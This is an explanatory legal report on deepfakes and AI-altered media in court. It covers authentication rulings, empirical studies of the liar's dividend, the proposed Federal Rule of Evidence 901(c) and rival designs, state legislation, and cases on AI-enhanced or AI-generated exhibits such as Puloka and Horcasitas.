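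The Iowa Supreme Court agreed unanimously in an opinion by Justice Mansfield, according to the appellate blog On Brief. Under Iowa's authentication rule, which resembles the federal one, the court held that a proponent can authenticate a recording through its distinctive characteristics and the surrounding circumstances, and that the woman's detailed identification was sufficient. The second ground involved Iowa's rule on duplicates, which has the same exception as the federal rule. The defence pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The court acknowledged the growing risk from AI but held that speculation alone did not raise a genuine question about the original's authenticity.

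The woman's testimony was in one respect stronger than ordinary recognition, because few people could have known what her bedroom, clothes and body looked like, and so few could have fabricated all of it. But it could not rule out every kind of alteration. Somebody with a genuine recording could, in principle, have changed the hand in it, and she could not have noticed the change because she had been asleep when the recording was made. The tenant's recognition of the ceiling carries less weight because the tenant is the person under suspicion.

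The defence could fairly reply that it had little means of getting the specific evidence of manipulation the court asked for. Such evidence usually comes from the native file or the device, and both were missing, with no proof that the defendant was at fault. An expert could still have examined the copy, though a video that has passed through messaging apps may contain few useful traces.

I still think the court's answer is the better one on these facts. If a missing device and the existence of AI were enough to exclude a recording, an abuser could keep it out of court by throwing away a phone. The jury also heard the identification and could decide for itself how convincing it was. The ruling would be harder to justify for a video whose only link to the defendant was a face that anyone could copy from social media.

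### Deepfake suggestions in the Tesla and Capitol cases

Amyda's lawyer argued that the video might be false. Tesla's lawyers raised a similar doubt less directly in *Huang v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in 2018. The dead driver's family wanted to question Elon Musk under oath about his public statements on the safety of Tesla's driver-assistance system, including remarks at a filmed conference in 2016. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk could not recall the details and that he, like many famous people, was the subject of many deepfakes. They offered no evidence that the conference video was one of them.

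Judge Evette Pennypacker of the Santa Clara County court called the argument "deeply troubling" in April 2023. She reasoned that it would let famous people avoid responsibility for what they had actually said, and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions for up to three hours. The dispute was about gathering evidence before trial, so she did not have to decide whether the video was admissible. Her order was practical because Musk was the person best able to say whether he had made the remarks, and a sworn denial would have exposed him to penalties for perjury.

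A landlord's lawyer who makes a vague suggestion about AI could face the same test. If the landlord is asked under oath, "Did you see the ceiling, and how big was the mark?", other evidence can contradict the answer.

Lawyers for Guy Reffitt and Joshua Doolin, who were prosecuted over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, also suggested that video evidence could be fabricated. Both men were convicted at trial. Their argument was unusually hard to make because police cameras, security cameras, journalists and the rioters themselves had all filmed the same events, so a forger would have had to produce footage that matched the other recordings. The ceiling photograph can't be compared with others in this way because nobody else took a picture.

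Like Amyda, the ruling on the text-message demonstration in *United States v. Peterson* distinguishes evidence about a particular item from the general fact that forgery is possible.

### Experiments on the liar's dividend

Judges in those cases resisted unsupported claims of fabrication, but the rulings do not show whether such claims persuade the people who decide the facts. Researchers have mostly studied voters, with mixed results.

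*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician and then, depending on their group, saw different invented responses from that politician. Some responses stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and others blamed political opponents to rally the politician's supporters. Both kinds raised support for the politician when participants had read about the scandal, and both did better than an apology or silence. They were largely ineffective when participants had seen video of the scandal.

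The second result is mildly reassuring for courts, where jurors can usually see the disputed item. It may not last, because the researchers ran the experiments before convincing AI video was common. People who have since made such videos on their phones may more easily believe that a real one is false. The setting also differs, because a politician's supporters have a reason to accept the excuse, while courts try to remove jurors who favour one side and let the opposing lawyer answer the claim.

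Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested a general warning about deepfakes, which is closer to what a jury might hear. In the two online experiments in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, some participants received the warning before watching political videos. The warning made them more likely to call the videos fake, including the real ones, and did not make them better at spotting manipulated videos.

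If jurors react the same way, a lawyer who spends ten minutes on the power of AI would make them doubt genuine photographs without helping them identify a false one. That is a good argument for the ruling in Peterson, and for requiring lawyers to connect AI to the disputed item before discussing it. It is also an argument against routine jury warnings about deepfakes. However, the participants watched short clips alone and had no other evidence. A juror in the ceiling case would also have the messages, the landlord's reply and the tenant's manner under questioning, which might make the effect much smaller.

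### The New Hampshire acquittal

In the disputes above, fabrication was a question about evidence, but New Hampshire has made some fabrications a crime, so prosecutors there must prove the fabrication beyond a reasonable doubt. The first prosecution under the law ended in an acquittal in September 2026.

The defendant, Jaxen Cole, was known for motorcycle stunts on social media. Prosecutors charged him with two felony counts, alleging that he had digitally manipulated a police officer's voice in body-camera video to embarrass or harass the officer. According to the Laconia Daily Sun, the video begins with the officer asking Cole about "taking off" up a hill. The officer then seems to praise Cole's riding and say how much he enjoys Cole's videos. The video appeared on Cole's account on Valentine's Day 2025, with a caption asking whether this cop would be his valentine.

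A New Hampshire jury found an internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges (Martin, *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*). *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) presented the verdict as an example of how hard it is to prove that content is AI-generated. Such proof is difficult in many cases, but the verdict doesn't show that this difficulty decided the case, because American criminal juries normally give no reasons for their verdicts.

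The wording of the law makes the AI explanation even less certain. The New Hampshire General Court's statute *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes* defines a deepfake as media in which someone has digitally altered a person's face, body or voice so that, for instance, the person appears to say something they never said. An alteration made with ordinary sound-editing software would meet that definition, so the prosecutors had to prove digital alteration but not the use of AI.

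They also had to prove that Cole acted knowingly and with a harmful purpose, such as embarrassing, harassing or defaming the officer. Akin Gump's *New Hampshire Imposes New Regulations on AI and Criminalizes Deepfakes* (2024) notes that the law does not cover satire or parody. Before the trial, Cole's lawyer told The Laconia Daily Sun that the video was "clearly protected as satire or parody". The jurors may have doubted that the video was altered, that Cole took part in altering it or that he had a harmful purpose, or they may have accepted that it was a joke. Different jurors may have had different reasons.

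Proving alteration may not have been the main obstacle, since original body-camera footage exists. The police declined to release it before trial, citing the pending case, but a prosecutor who has the original can play the two versions side by side. Such a good comparison is rarely available when someone is accused of faking a photograph.

An acquittal in a deepfake case does not necessarily mean that detection failed. In an earlier New Hampshire case, nobody disputed the use of AI. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that Steven Kramer, a political consultant, admitted orchestrating calls to thousands of voters in an AI-generated voice resembling President Biden's. Prosecutors charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and the jury acquitted him on every count. Kramer and Cole were charged under different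 laws, so Kramer's verdict is not direct evidence about Cole's.

### What penalties can deter

Judge Kolakowski wanted her ruling to send a "chilling message" to other litigants, but its effect on them is unknown. A penalty deters people who know about it, expect to be caught and have something to lose. Each of these conditions is doubtful for some people who might fake a photograph.

The chance of being caught is the weakest of the three. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals court judge, observed that the Mendones videos were crude enough for the judge in that case to spot, and that many people would already struggle to spot better ones. If a forger expects only one fake in fifty to be caught, a harsher penalty would deter them only slightly more. Spending the same effort on detection, for example by making parties produce native files early, would probably deter more.

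Lawyers have more to lose than their clients, since a lawyer who knowingly offers a fake can lose the right to practise. That gives them a reason to question a client's photograph before submitting it. People who represent themselves, as the Mendoneses did and many tenants do, have no lawyer to make this check. Schlegel told Legal Futures' readers that a rule then under consideration, which would hold AI-generated evidence to the reliability standards for expert testimony, might not have stopped what happened in a case brought without lawyers.

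Dismissal also threatens only the party bringing a claim, such as a plaintiff who fakes a photograph. A defendant who does so can face a default judgment, in which the court treats the defence as abandoned and finds for the plaintiff. A court could impose that on a landlord who submitted a picture edited to show a clean ceiling. An informant has no claim to lose, so obstruction charges matter in cases like the one in Texas.

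People who falsely call genuine evidence fake face much less risk than people who fabricate evidence. In Amyda and the Tesla case, the only consequence was that the argument failed. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 requires a lawyer who signs a court filing to have a reasonable basis for its factual claims and denials, and a judge can penalise a breach. But the rule does not cover disputes over pretrial evidence-gathering, and a lawyer can often comply by saying only that an image "could" be AI-generated. In criminal cases, defendants have wide freedom to question the prosecution's proof because they do not have to prove anything.

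A good reason not to make the penalties equal is that a heavy penalty for a failed accusation would deter honest people as well as dishonest ones. The landlord may have seen a hand-sized mark and be right that the photograph is false, yet be unable to show how the tenant altered it. Judges can avoid deterring honest accusations by reserving penalties for parties who knew the item was genuine, such as a landlord whose own messages describe a metre-wide stain.

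### Why reported cases undercount fakes

A fake becomes a reported case only if someone suspects it and has the money and motive to challenge it, and the dispute lasts until a judge issues a written ruling. To illustrate with invented numbers, if parties submit 100 fakes, opponents suspect 50 and challenge 25 of those, and a quarter of the challenges lead to a written ruling, about six fakes become reported cases.

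The Federal Judicial Center noted a gap of this kind in its survey of federal judges, because some deepfake disputes that judges remembered had never produced a filing or ruling on the docket. The survey also did not cover state courts, where most family and housing cases take place. Brinsa mentions a Virginia state judge who described family cases as a hotbed for fabricated images. That is one judge's impression, but parents fighting over custody have strong motives to fabricate images and plenty of ordinary pictures of each other to alter.

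The fakes that are detected are also a poor sample of all fakes. Judge Kolakowski noticed a colour figure on a black-and-white background. A careful forger would have matched the two, and she might then have missed the fake. Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reports that Hany Farid, a professor, now finds that deepfakes evade detection tools he created. Some of the fakes that fool specialists have presumably fooled judges too, and no court opinion describes them.

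Cases in which a false claim of fabrication succeeded are even harder to find. Amyda's case reached the Iowa Supreme Court because the jury convicted him and he appealed. Had the jury believed that the video was a deepfake, it would have acquitted him without giving a reason, and the prosecution could not have appealed. Appeals courts therefore see mostly the deepfake defences that failed. Even many such rulings would be very weak evidence of how often the defence persuades juries, though they would be good evidence of how judges treat it.

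## Proposed rules for images suspected of being AI fabrications

Under Iowa's ordinary evidence rules, the court in Amyda expected the defence to produce specific evidence of manipulation. A draft amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence, Rule 901(c), would require similar evidence from anyone who claims that AI fabricated an item. If they produced it, the other side would have to persuade the judge that the item was genuine. The advisory committee has neither approved the draft nor published it for comment. The draft still matters because many states follow the federal rules, and because the debate over it has covered most of the choices involved in writing any rule on deepfakes.

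### What the opponent must show first

Under the draft rule in Furman's report, a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item "in whole or in part" would have to present evidence "sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". Rule 901(a) already applies this sufficiency standard to the party offering the item. The judge would decide whether a reasonable person could find that AI had fabricated the item. If not, the item would have to pass only the usual authentication test.

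The drafters wanted to spare proponents from proving that every picture or recording is not a deepfake. Capra told the May meeting about a New York appeals court that had excluded a video as an insufficiently authenticated deepfake. A dissenting judge objected that the majority was making proponents disprove fabrication in every case. Capra said the draft would change that result.

Committee members disagreed about how hard the first showing would be. The Department of Justice's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, asked how anyone could make that showing if deepfakes are undetectable. Furman worried that it could be too easy, because a defendant might need only a sworn statement that they were not the person in a video. Capra replied that the judge would still have to find such a statement sufficient.

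Both could be right, because the difficulty of the showing depends on what the opponent knows. The landlord saw the ceiling and can testify that the mark was the size of a hand. A reasonable jury could believe this and infer that someone had altered the picture. A landlord who bought the building after the repainting could not testify about the mark's size and would need a forensic finding or records from the tenant's phone. The showing would therefore be easiest for opponents with first-hand knowledge, including those willing to lie about what they saw.

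In a memo of 15 September 2026, Capra proposed listing facts that could support the first showing. Brinsa gives eight:

- missing or odd metadata
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or compression artifacts
- no native file when the proponent offers a later version
- gaps in the chain of custody that left room for tampering
- glitches in the sound or its synchronisation
- the proponent's known use of generative AI tools
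- independent evidence that contradicts the item

Brinsa points out that at most two of these signs concern what a person can see or hear in the item itself, so the list is usable even when a fake looks perfect. But several of the signs are common in genuine photographs. The landlord's compressed copy of the ceiling photograph lacks most of its metadata and is not the native file, so three of the eight signs are present even if no one has done anything wrong. Plenty of honest people also use AI image tools. Independent contradicting evidence, such as an inspection photo showing a small mark, would be far more informative to the judge than any of these signs.

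### What the proponent must then prove

If the landlord made the first showing, the court could admit the photograph only if the tenant persuaded the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. (Furman's summary at one point mistakenly puts this burden on the opponent, but the draft text and its note both put it on the proponent.) If the judge found the two sides equally convincing, the jury would not see the photograph.

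Testimony from a witness with knowledge normally satisfies Rule 901(a), but under the proposed rule the judge would have to weigh it after the opponent had produced some evidence of fabrication. The drafters also note that a deepfake can fool even a sincere witness. For both reasons, they expect that such testimony would not ordinarily be enough.

The drafters' second reason fits the tenant whose flatmate secretly edited the picture. It applies less well to a witness who took the photograph, kept the phone locked and remembers that the stain reached from the light fitting to the curtain rail. The word "ordinarily" allows a judge to believe that witness, though a cautious tenant would bring more evidence. The law firm Quinn Emanuel suggests metadata, chain-of-custody documents and expert testimony. The landlord's reply to the original message might help the tenant more than any of these and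 would cost nothing.

Capra and Furman agreed that even after the judge admitted an item, the opponent could still argue to the jury that it was fake, just as a defendant can argue that an admitted confession was coerced. A proponent whose item was excluded could not argue to the jury that it was real, because jurors cannot consider excluded evidence.

### Scope, definition and notice

The draft applies to any evidence that generative AI might fabricate, including documents. It also covers items offered under Rule 902, so a technician's certificate would not exempt the tenant's file from a challenge. It would not apply when everyone agrees that AI made an image, such as when prosecutors offer AI-generated child abuse images to prove that a defendant possessed them.

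Forgeries made without generative AI would stay under the existing rules. Judge James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee, asked why the draft should treat them differently from AI fabrications. Capra answered that AI fabrications are becoming more common and are easier to make and harder to detect. Furman wondered about covering all fakes, which would remove the need to define generative AI, but Capra feared that this would unsettle established law on matters such as social media posts.

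Limiting the rule to one kind of tool creates a problem. If the flatmate had enlarged the stain by hand in Photoshop, the picture would be just as false, but the draft would not apply. The landlord's testimony about the stain's size suggests that the picture is wrong, but doesn't show how anyone altered it. A judge might infer that AI was the most likely method because it is so easy to use, but a strict judge could refuse to hold the inquiry.

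The draft defines generative AI as a computer system that imitates the structure and characteristics of its input data to create "derived synthetic content". The drafters took this definition from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked. One committee member could not tell what the definition was meant to cover. Phone cameras pose a difficulty because some use AI to invent fine detail in poor light. A judge would probably not call a sharpened edge "fabricated", but the draft doesn't require the AI-made part of a picture to matter to the dispute. Adding that requirement would stop the landlord from demanding an inquiry just because the phone had smoothed the paint.

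The challenger would have to give reasonable notice before trial, unless the judge ordered otherwise. At the May meeting the committee decided against requiring written notice and agreed that all other parties, not only opposing ones, should have a chance to respond. Shapiro predicted that judges would routinely excuse criminal defendants from giving notice, because defendants are unwilling to reveal their trial strategy. Another member imagined a defendant who, mid-trial, plays a fabricated video of a witness cooperating with the government. The notice requirement would not prevent that surprise because it binds only the party challenging an item. Once the government had seen the video, it could still use the first-showing procedure.

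The draft also relies on existing rules to deal with a lawyer's general suggestion that nobody can trust pictures any more. Besides *Peterson*, the drafters cite *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), in which a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defendant because the defence lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

### The survey of federal judges

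Whether federal courts need the rule depends partly on how often the problem arises. At the committee's November 2025 meeting, several judges wanted to know more before proposing anything, and Furman suggested a survey, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues*.

The Federal Judicial Center carried out the survey in January 2026. It contacted all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges, and the judges of the Court of International Trade and the Court of Federal Claims. Of those asked, 931 (45%) replied. Brinsa reports that fifteen said a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and that most of the fifteen had seen this happen once. Two judges left the question blank.

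The fifteen judges make up 1.6% of those who replied. More than 1,100 others did not reply. The 1.6% may be too high if judges who had encountered deepfakes were more likely to answer, or too low if the busiest trial judges ignored the survey. Neither bias seems likely to change the conclusion that such encounters are rare.

A more serious limit is that the judges reported challenges rather than confirmed fakes. The fifteen could include both fabrications and false accusations against genuine evidence, and would leave out any fake that nobody questioned. The figure also can't be turned into a rate per exhibit, because nobody knows how many photographs these judges had admitted. A bankruptcy judge who handles mainly financial records would have had few chances to see a disputed photograph.

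The Center also asked judges who had not faced a deepfake challenge how they would handle one, and 82% said they would require some initial showing before considering it. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes that a bare objection would fail in most federal courtrooms. If so, judges would apply the draft's first step without an amendment. The second step would need one, because Rule 901(a) sets a lower standard of proof that judges cannot raise. One committee member gave this explanation when another asked whether judges could shift the burden under the existing rules. A narrow majority of the judges who had not faced a challenge also wanted the rules amended.

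### Rival designs

The retired federal judge Paul Grimm and the computer science professor Maura Grossman proposed a balancing test. In its later form, the opponent of an item of evidence would have to show that a jury could reasonably find that AI had altered or fabricated it. The proponent would then have to show that the item's value as proof outweighed its prejudicial effect on the opponent. This test is stricter than Rule 403, under which a judge admits an item unless the prejudice substantially outweighs its value.

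Balancing is attractive because it takes account of the harm a mistake would do. Suppose a judge thinks a recording of a defendant confessing is 60% likely to be genuine. The judge would admit it under draft Rule 901(c), because it is more likely than not to be genuine. The judge could exclude it under the balancing test, because a 40% risk of fabrication is large and jurors would find a confession almost impossible to disregard. The main objection is that a fake has no value as proof, so the judge must still estimate whether the item is genuine before balancing. Two judges who agreed on 60% could also reach opposite rulings, which would make the outcome hard for the parties to predict.

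Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, wants judges instead of juries to decide whether evidence is authentic. Under her original proposal for audiovisual evidence, the judge would tell jurors to accept an admitted item as genuine. Delfino argued in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* that studies are beginning to show that jurors can't really detect deepfakes, and that calling deepfakes just another form of forgery understates the problem. She said the committee dismissed the proposal "out of hand".

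Her design deals with the liar's dividend more directly than the others, because a lawyer could not ask jurors to doubt a recording that the judge had found genuine. But it would also stop a defendant from arguing to the jury that a video was fabricated, which is hard to reconcile with the right to a jury trial. The tenant and landlord would also need the judge's ruling on the photograph even if the landlord had no evidence against it.

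| Design | Opponent's first showing | Test for admission | Final decision on authenticity in a jury trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | None | A reasonable jury could find the item genuine | Jury |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | A reasonable person could find AI fabrication | If the showing succeeds, the judge must find the item more likely than not genuine | Jury, if the judge admits it |
| Grimm and Grossman | A reasonable jury could find AI alteration or fabrication | If the showing succeeds, value as proof must outweigh prejudice | Jury, if the judge admits it |
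| Delfino | None | The judge must find the item more likely than not genuine | Judge |

Some committee members would leave the rules unchanged. One argued that forgeries have always been hard to detect, that judges have long dealt with them and that offering fabricated evidence is already a crime. When someone disputes a signature, he said, litigants call experts to help jurors decide. Shapiro added that courts have handled photoshopped evidence for years, and that the contest between AI generators and detectors might look quite different within two years, so a rule written for the technology of 2026 could be out of date when it took effect.

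The best reply is that if the committee waits until federal courts have many deepfake cases, a rule will arrive years after them. The Federal Public Defender on the committee favoured publishing the draft for this reason, and another member thought it would be a mistake not to be vigilant. Publication would not have committed anyone to the rule, but it would have drawn comments from people who deal with disputed images every day.

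The case for the draft is still weaker than its supporters suggest. Judges already reject unsupported accusations, so the draft would mainly make it harder to admit an image that an opponent has credibly challenged. That would be worthwhile when the only support is a witness who recognises a face, but would matter much less when proponents already bring the native file and other supporting evidence.

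### The cost of making and answering a challenge

The first showing protects proponents from empty accusations, but it could also defeat an honest opponent who cannot pay for an expert. A father in a custody case who is shown a fabricated photograph of himself drinking beside a sleeping child can swear that the scene never happened. If the judge wants more than a denial, the father will need an expert to examine the file, and civil litigants generally have no right to one at public expense.

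Criminal defendants are in a somewhat better position. A federal court can pay for an expert if a defendant cannot afford one and persuades the judge that the expert is necessary. But the defence may have only a copy of the file while the prosecution holds the device. A defendant could instead deny under oath that the recording is authentic. Rule 104(d) protects a defendant who testifies on a preliminary question from cross-examination about other issues in the case, but many defence lawyers would still be reluctant to let a client testify before trial.

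Proponents would bear costs too. If the landlord swore that the mark was small, the tenant might have to pay a technician to copy the phone and explain its records. A landlord with more money could use the rule to make a small claim too expensive to pursue. A judge could avoid some of this by letting parties rely on inexpensive evidence, such as the phone itself and the original messages, before asking for an expert. The draft permits that but does not require it.

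### From the first proposals to the Boston meeting

The committee began work on AI in 2023. In November 2024 it backed the drafting of two rules, one on deepfakes and one on machine-generated evidence, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024). The second became draft Rule 707. Based on the same meeting, Ralph Losey, a lawyer who shares Grimm and Grossman's concerns, predicted in e-Discovery Team's *WARNING* (2024) that the committee would do little or nothing about deepfakes. The committee did write a deepfake rule, but two years later it had not published it.

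In 2025 the committee chose to keep the draft in reserve. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* explains that members saw less need for public comment on deepfakes and wanted a text they could bring forward quickly if problems arose. Having a draft ready saves little time beyond the drafting itself, because the committee would still have to publish the rule, consider comments and obtain several more approvals. By May 2026 a deepfake amendment had been before the committee at six successive meetings, according to the agenda of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026).

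Members were still divided in May, and Furman proposed hearing from technical experts and trial lawyers in the autumn. According to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of corporations and defence lawyers, the committee planned the October event to examine whether both draft rules were necessary and, if so, how to make them workable as the technology changed. LCJ also wanted the committee to consider whether, once a judge has admitted AI-generated evidence, the other side can properly test it at trial if there is no expert to cross-examine. This question matters mainly for draft Rule 707.

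The committee opened its 15 October 2026 meeting in Boston with a panel on deepfakes. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee that AI images keep improving and that she does not expect there to be a scientific method for detecting them in the future. She added that each company has its own watermarking system, so there is no universal way to check where content came from. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) led with the companies' warnings.

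Anderson and Norder know the technology well, but both also work on systems for labelling AI content, which look more necessary if detection fails. Brinsa treats Anderson's statement about the future as a prediction and notes that the panel included other specialists, among them Hany Farid and James Horan of the US standards agency NIST. If the companies are right, their warning supports only part of the draft. It strengthens the argument against relying on a witness who recognises the scene, but it also weakens the argument that judges will learn to spot fakes, and an opponent who has only the image would find it harder to make the first showing.

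Law360 reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project. It attributes the slow progress to worries about the burden on litigators, the mismatch between fast technology and slow rulemaking, and the difficulty of defining AI. The Standing Committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. A rule published in summer 2027 would probably not take effect until December 2029.

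### State legislation

States can act sooner, and Louisiana already has. Its Act 250 of 2025 requires attorneys to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it to a court. An attorney breaches this duty by offering false or artificially manipulated evidence without disclosing the problem, if the attorney knew of it or should have discovered it through reasonable diligence.

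The law applies even to photographs nobody has challenged, and before the other side has spent anything. A lawyer representing the tenant in Louisiana would have good reason to ask for the phone, compare its file with the copy in the messages and find out who else had used the device. The lawyer might still miss the flatmate's edit, but reasonable diligence does not require certainty. The law's main gap is that it does not cover people who represent themselves, as the plaintiffs in Mendones did.

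In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 11, a bill that would have required the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to study AI's effect on evidence and develop any rules judges needed to assess it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October.

A New York bill would go further than the federal draft. Under the bill, a court could admit evidence created by AI only if independent, admissible evidence substantially supported it and the proponent proved that the particular use of AI was reliable and accurate. This rule would suit an image whose proponent admits that AI made it. It is less helpful for the ceiling photograph, because the tenant denies using AI and the court would first have to decide whether the rule applied.

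## Photographs openly enhanced or altered with AI

A party may openly use AI to sharpen a blurred recording or to create a scene that no camera captured. The dispute is then about what the result can still prove.

### How AI upscaling differs from ordinary enlargement

A digital image file stores numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel in a grid. Brightening the image raises those numbers by a fixed rule. If the tenant brightens the ceiling photograph, the edge of the stain stays where it was, but a strong contrast adjustment could make a faint mark look dark.

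Enlarging an image means adding pixels that the camera never recorded. Conventional methods calculate their values from nearby original pixels. Nearest-neighbour enlargement copies the closest pixel, while bilinear and bicubic methods blend several. These methods use no information about what faces or number plates look like.

Developers train an AI upscaling model on many images until it can predict the sharp detail that usually goes with a blurred pattern. The model then adds detail that is plausible given its training, whether or not that detail was in the scene.

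A blurred number plate shows the difference. Suppose each letter on the plate is drawn on a grid of four squares by four:

| Row | O | U | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □■■□ | ■□□■ | ■□□■ |
| 2 | ■□□■ | ■□□■ | □■■□ |
| 3 | ■□□■ | ■□□■ | □■■□ |
| 4 | □■■□ | □■■□ | ■□□■ |

The camera is so far away that each pixel covers a two-by-two block of squares and records their average. In all three letters, every block contains two black squares and two white ones, so each letter shrinks to the same four mid-grey pixels. Two black squares can be arranged in a block in six ways, so four blocks allow 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 patterns that produce these pixels. Few of the 1,293 patterns besides the three letters look like letters.

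Conventional enlargement turns the four pixels into a larger grey square, and the letter stays unreadable. An AI model may produce a crisp O. Suppose half of the training plates that shrink to this grey pattern had an O, 30% had a U and 20% had an X. A model that always produced an O would be wrong on half of similar plates, and its wrong letters would look as sharp as its right ones.

The grey pixels still contain some information. An H on the same grid would have three black squares in each of the top two blocks, so the upper pixels would be darker. An examiner could therefore report that the image fits an O, a U or an X but not an H. A viewer who sees only the crisp O can't tell that a U or an X would also fit. Other frames of a video might narrow the choice further, because the plate would fall differently on the camera's pixels.

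Better software will not remove the problem. *When AI Invents the Pixels*, Resch's guide for defence lawyers, describes a 2024 study from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS proving that uncertainty about the true scene grows as a restored image becomes more realistic. Perfect realism requires at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the restoration task.

The top left square of the letter shows a similar trade-off. It is black in half of the training plates (those with a U or an X). If white is 0 and black is 1, a model that paints the square mid-grey is always wrong by 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25. A model that paints it fully black or fully white, as on a real plate, is right half the time and wrong by 1 the other half, so its average squared error is 0.5, twice as high.

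### State v. Puloka

A Washington state court ruled on AI upscaling in March 2024, in the trial of Joshua Puloka for three murders. Puloka claimed self-defence in the 2021 shooting. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of it on an iPhone. According to KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*, the bystander first shared the clip on Snapchat. The original was already in evidence, but the defence also wanted the jury to see an enhanced version.

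The defence's expert, Brian Racherbaeumer, was a videographer and filmmaker without forensic training. He had processed the clip with Topaz Video AI, a commercial upscaling program, and then edited it in Adobe Premiere Pro. He said this had added sharpness and definition and smoothed the edges. He did not know what videos the developers had used to train the models or whether the models used generative AI, according to Casebriefsco's *State v. Puloka*.

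The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who had testified about equally often for each side in other cases. He said the enhanced version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original, and objects in it had changed shape and colour. The processing had also removed traces of how the phone had compressed the video. Compressed video stores some frames whole and rebuilds others from their neighbours, and an analyst needs to tell them apart before relying on a small movement.

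Enlarging a picture four times in each direction always produces sixteen times as many pixels, even with the nearest-neighbour method that Fredericks recommended, so the sixteenfold increase is less damaging than it sounds. His stronger points were that the tool had changed what the original showed and that nobody could check how. He did not object to commercial software as such, since he named Premiere Pro among the programs that reproduce the accepted enlargement methods.

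The judge applied the *Frye* test, which some states use for novel scientific evidence. It required the defence, as the proponent, to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts the method. The judge held that this community was forensic video analysts, not everyone who produces videos. According to Expert Witness Profiler's *Washington Court Rules against Admitting AI-Enhanced Video as Evidence* (2024), the main findings were that forensic analysts had not peer-reviewed the tool, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it.

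The judge also excluded the video under Washington's rules on expert testimony and unfair prejudice. According to Resch, the judge wrote that the enhanced version "does not show with integrity what actually happened" and feared a "trial within a trial" about the software. The jury saw only the original and convicted Puloka in May 2024. He was sentenced to life without parole.

The ruling does not bind other courts, and the defence had presented a weak case for the software. A better-prepared expert could have recorded the program's version and settings, which might have made the result reproducible. A reproducible result can still be inaccurate, because a model can produce the same wrong letter every time. To show accuracy, the defence would also have needed to test the software on similar footage for which the true scene was known. Writing in the January 2026 issue of *Criminal Legal News*,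 Resch knew of no published US decision that had approved generative enhancement as trial evidence.

### The police photograph in Westbrook, Maine

AI can alter a photograph of evidence even when the user asks for an unrelated change. In June 2025, police in Westbrook, Maine, photographed drugs they had seized from a house. An officer asked ChatGPT to add the department's badge to the picture, and the department posted the result on Facebook. According to the Sun Journal, hundreds of people commented, many pointing out malformed text and muddled lines.

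The department denied on Tuesday morning that the picture was AI-generated. It wrote that the packaging was probably foreign and that gibberish was common on illegal goods. Within hours the officer showed a captain the original, in which the text was in English. The altered version also obscured some items and removed others. Reed reports in *Police department apologizes for sharing AI-altered photo of seized drugs* that the department published the original at 12:50 p.m. that day and apologised. It has since stopped using AI for social media posts.

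The picture was publicity, not a court exhibit, and the police still had the drugs. But the denial is an example of honest people vouching for a false picture. The department explained away the visible errors even though it had the drugs to compare with the picture and an officer who had been at the scene.

The error also shows why an AI tool is a poor choice for adding a label to evidence. An image model may redraw the whole frame, whereas ordinary software can place a badge over one corner without changing any other pixels.

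Phones also process pictures automatically and may save only the processed version. The Westbrook officer could recover the original, but a phone user may have no untouched version to compare. Even the "original" in Puloka had been processed by an iPhone.

The best remedy is to take pictures that need little processing. The tenant could have photographed the stain in daylight, up close and without zoom, with a tape measure against the ceiling. Some phones can also save a raw file, which keeps data closer to the sensor's readings.

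### The AI video of Christopher Pelkey

Software can also create a video of a person making a statement they never made, and a court may know this from the start. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which a likeness of Pelkey told the court it was an AI recreation and forgave Horcasitas. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) reports that Wales wrote the words herself.

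Judge Todd Lang said that he loved the video and that the forgiveness felt genuine. He imposed the maximum sentence of ten and a half years, which was more than prosecutors had requested.

On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction in *State v. Horcasitas* but set aside the sentence and ordered a new sentencing hearing. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) explains that the court accepted the genuine recordings in the video but found the AI depiction unreliable because it presented the sister's imagined statements as coming directly from the victim. Because Horcasitas had not objected at the hearing, he had to meet the demanding standard of showing fundamental error, and the court held that he did.

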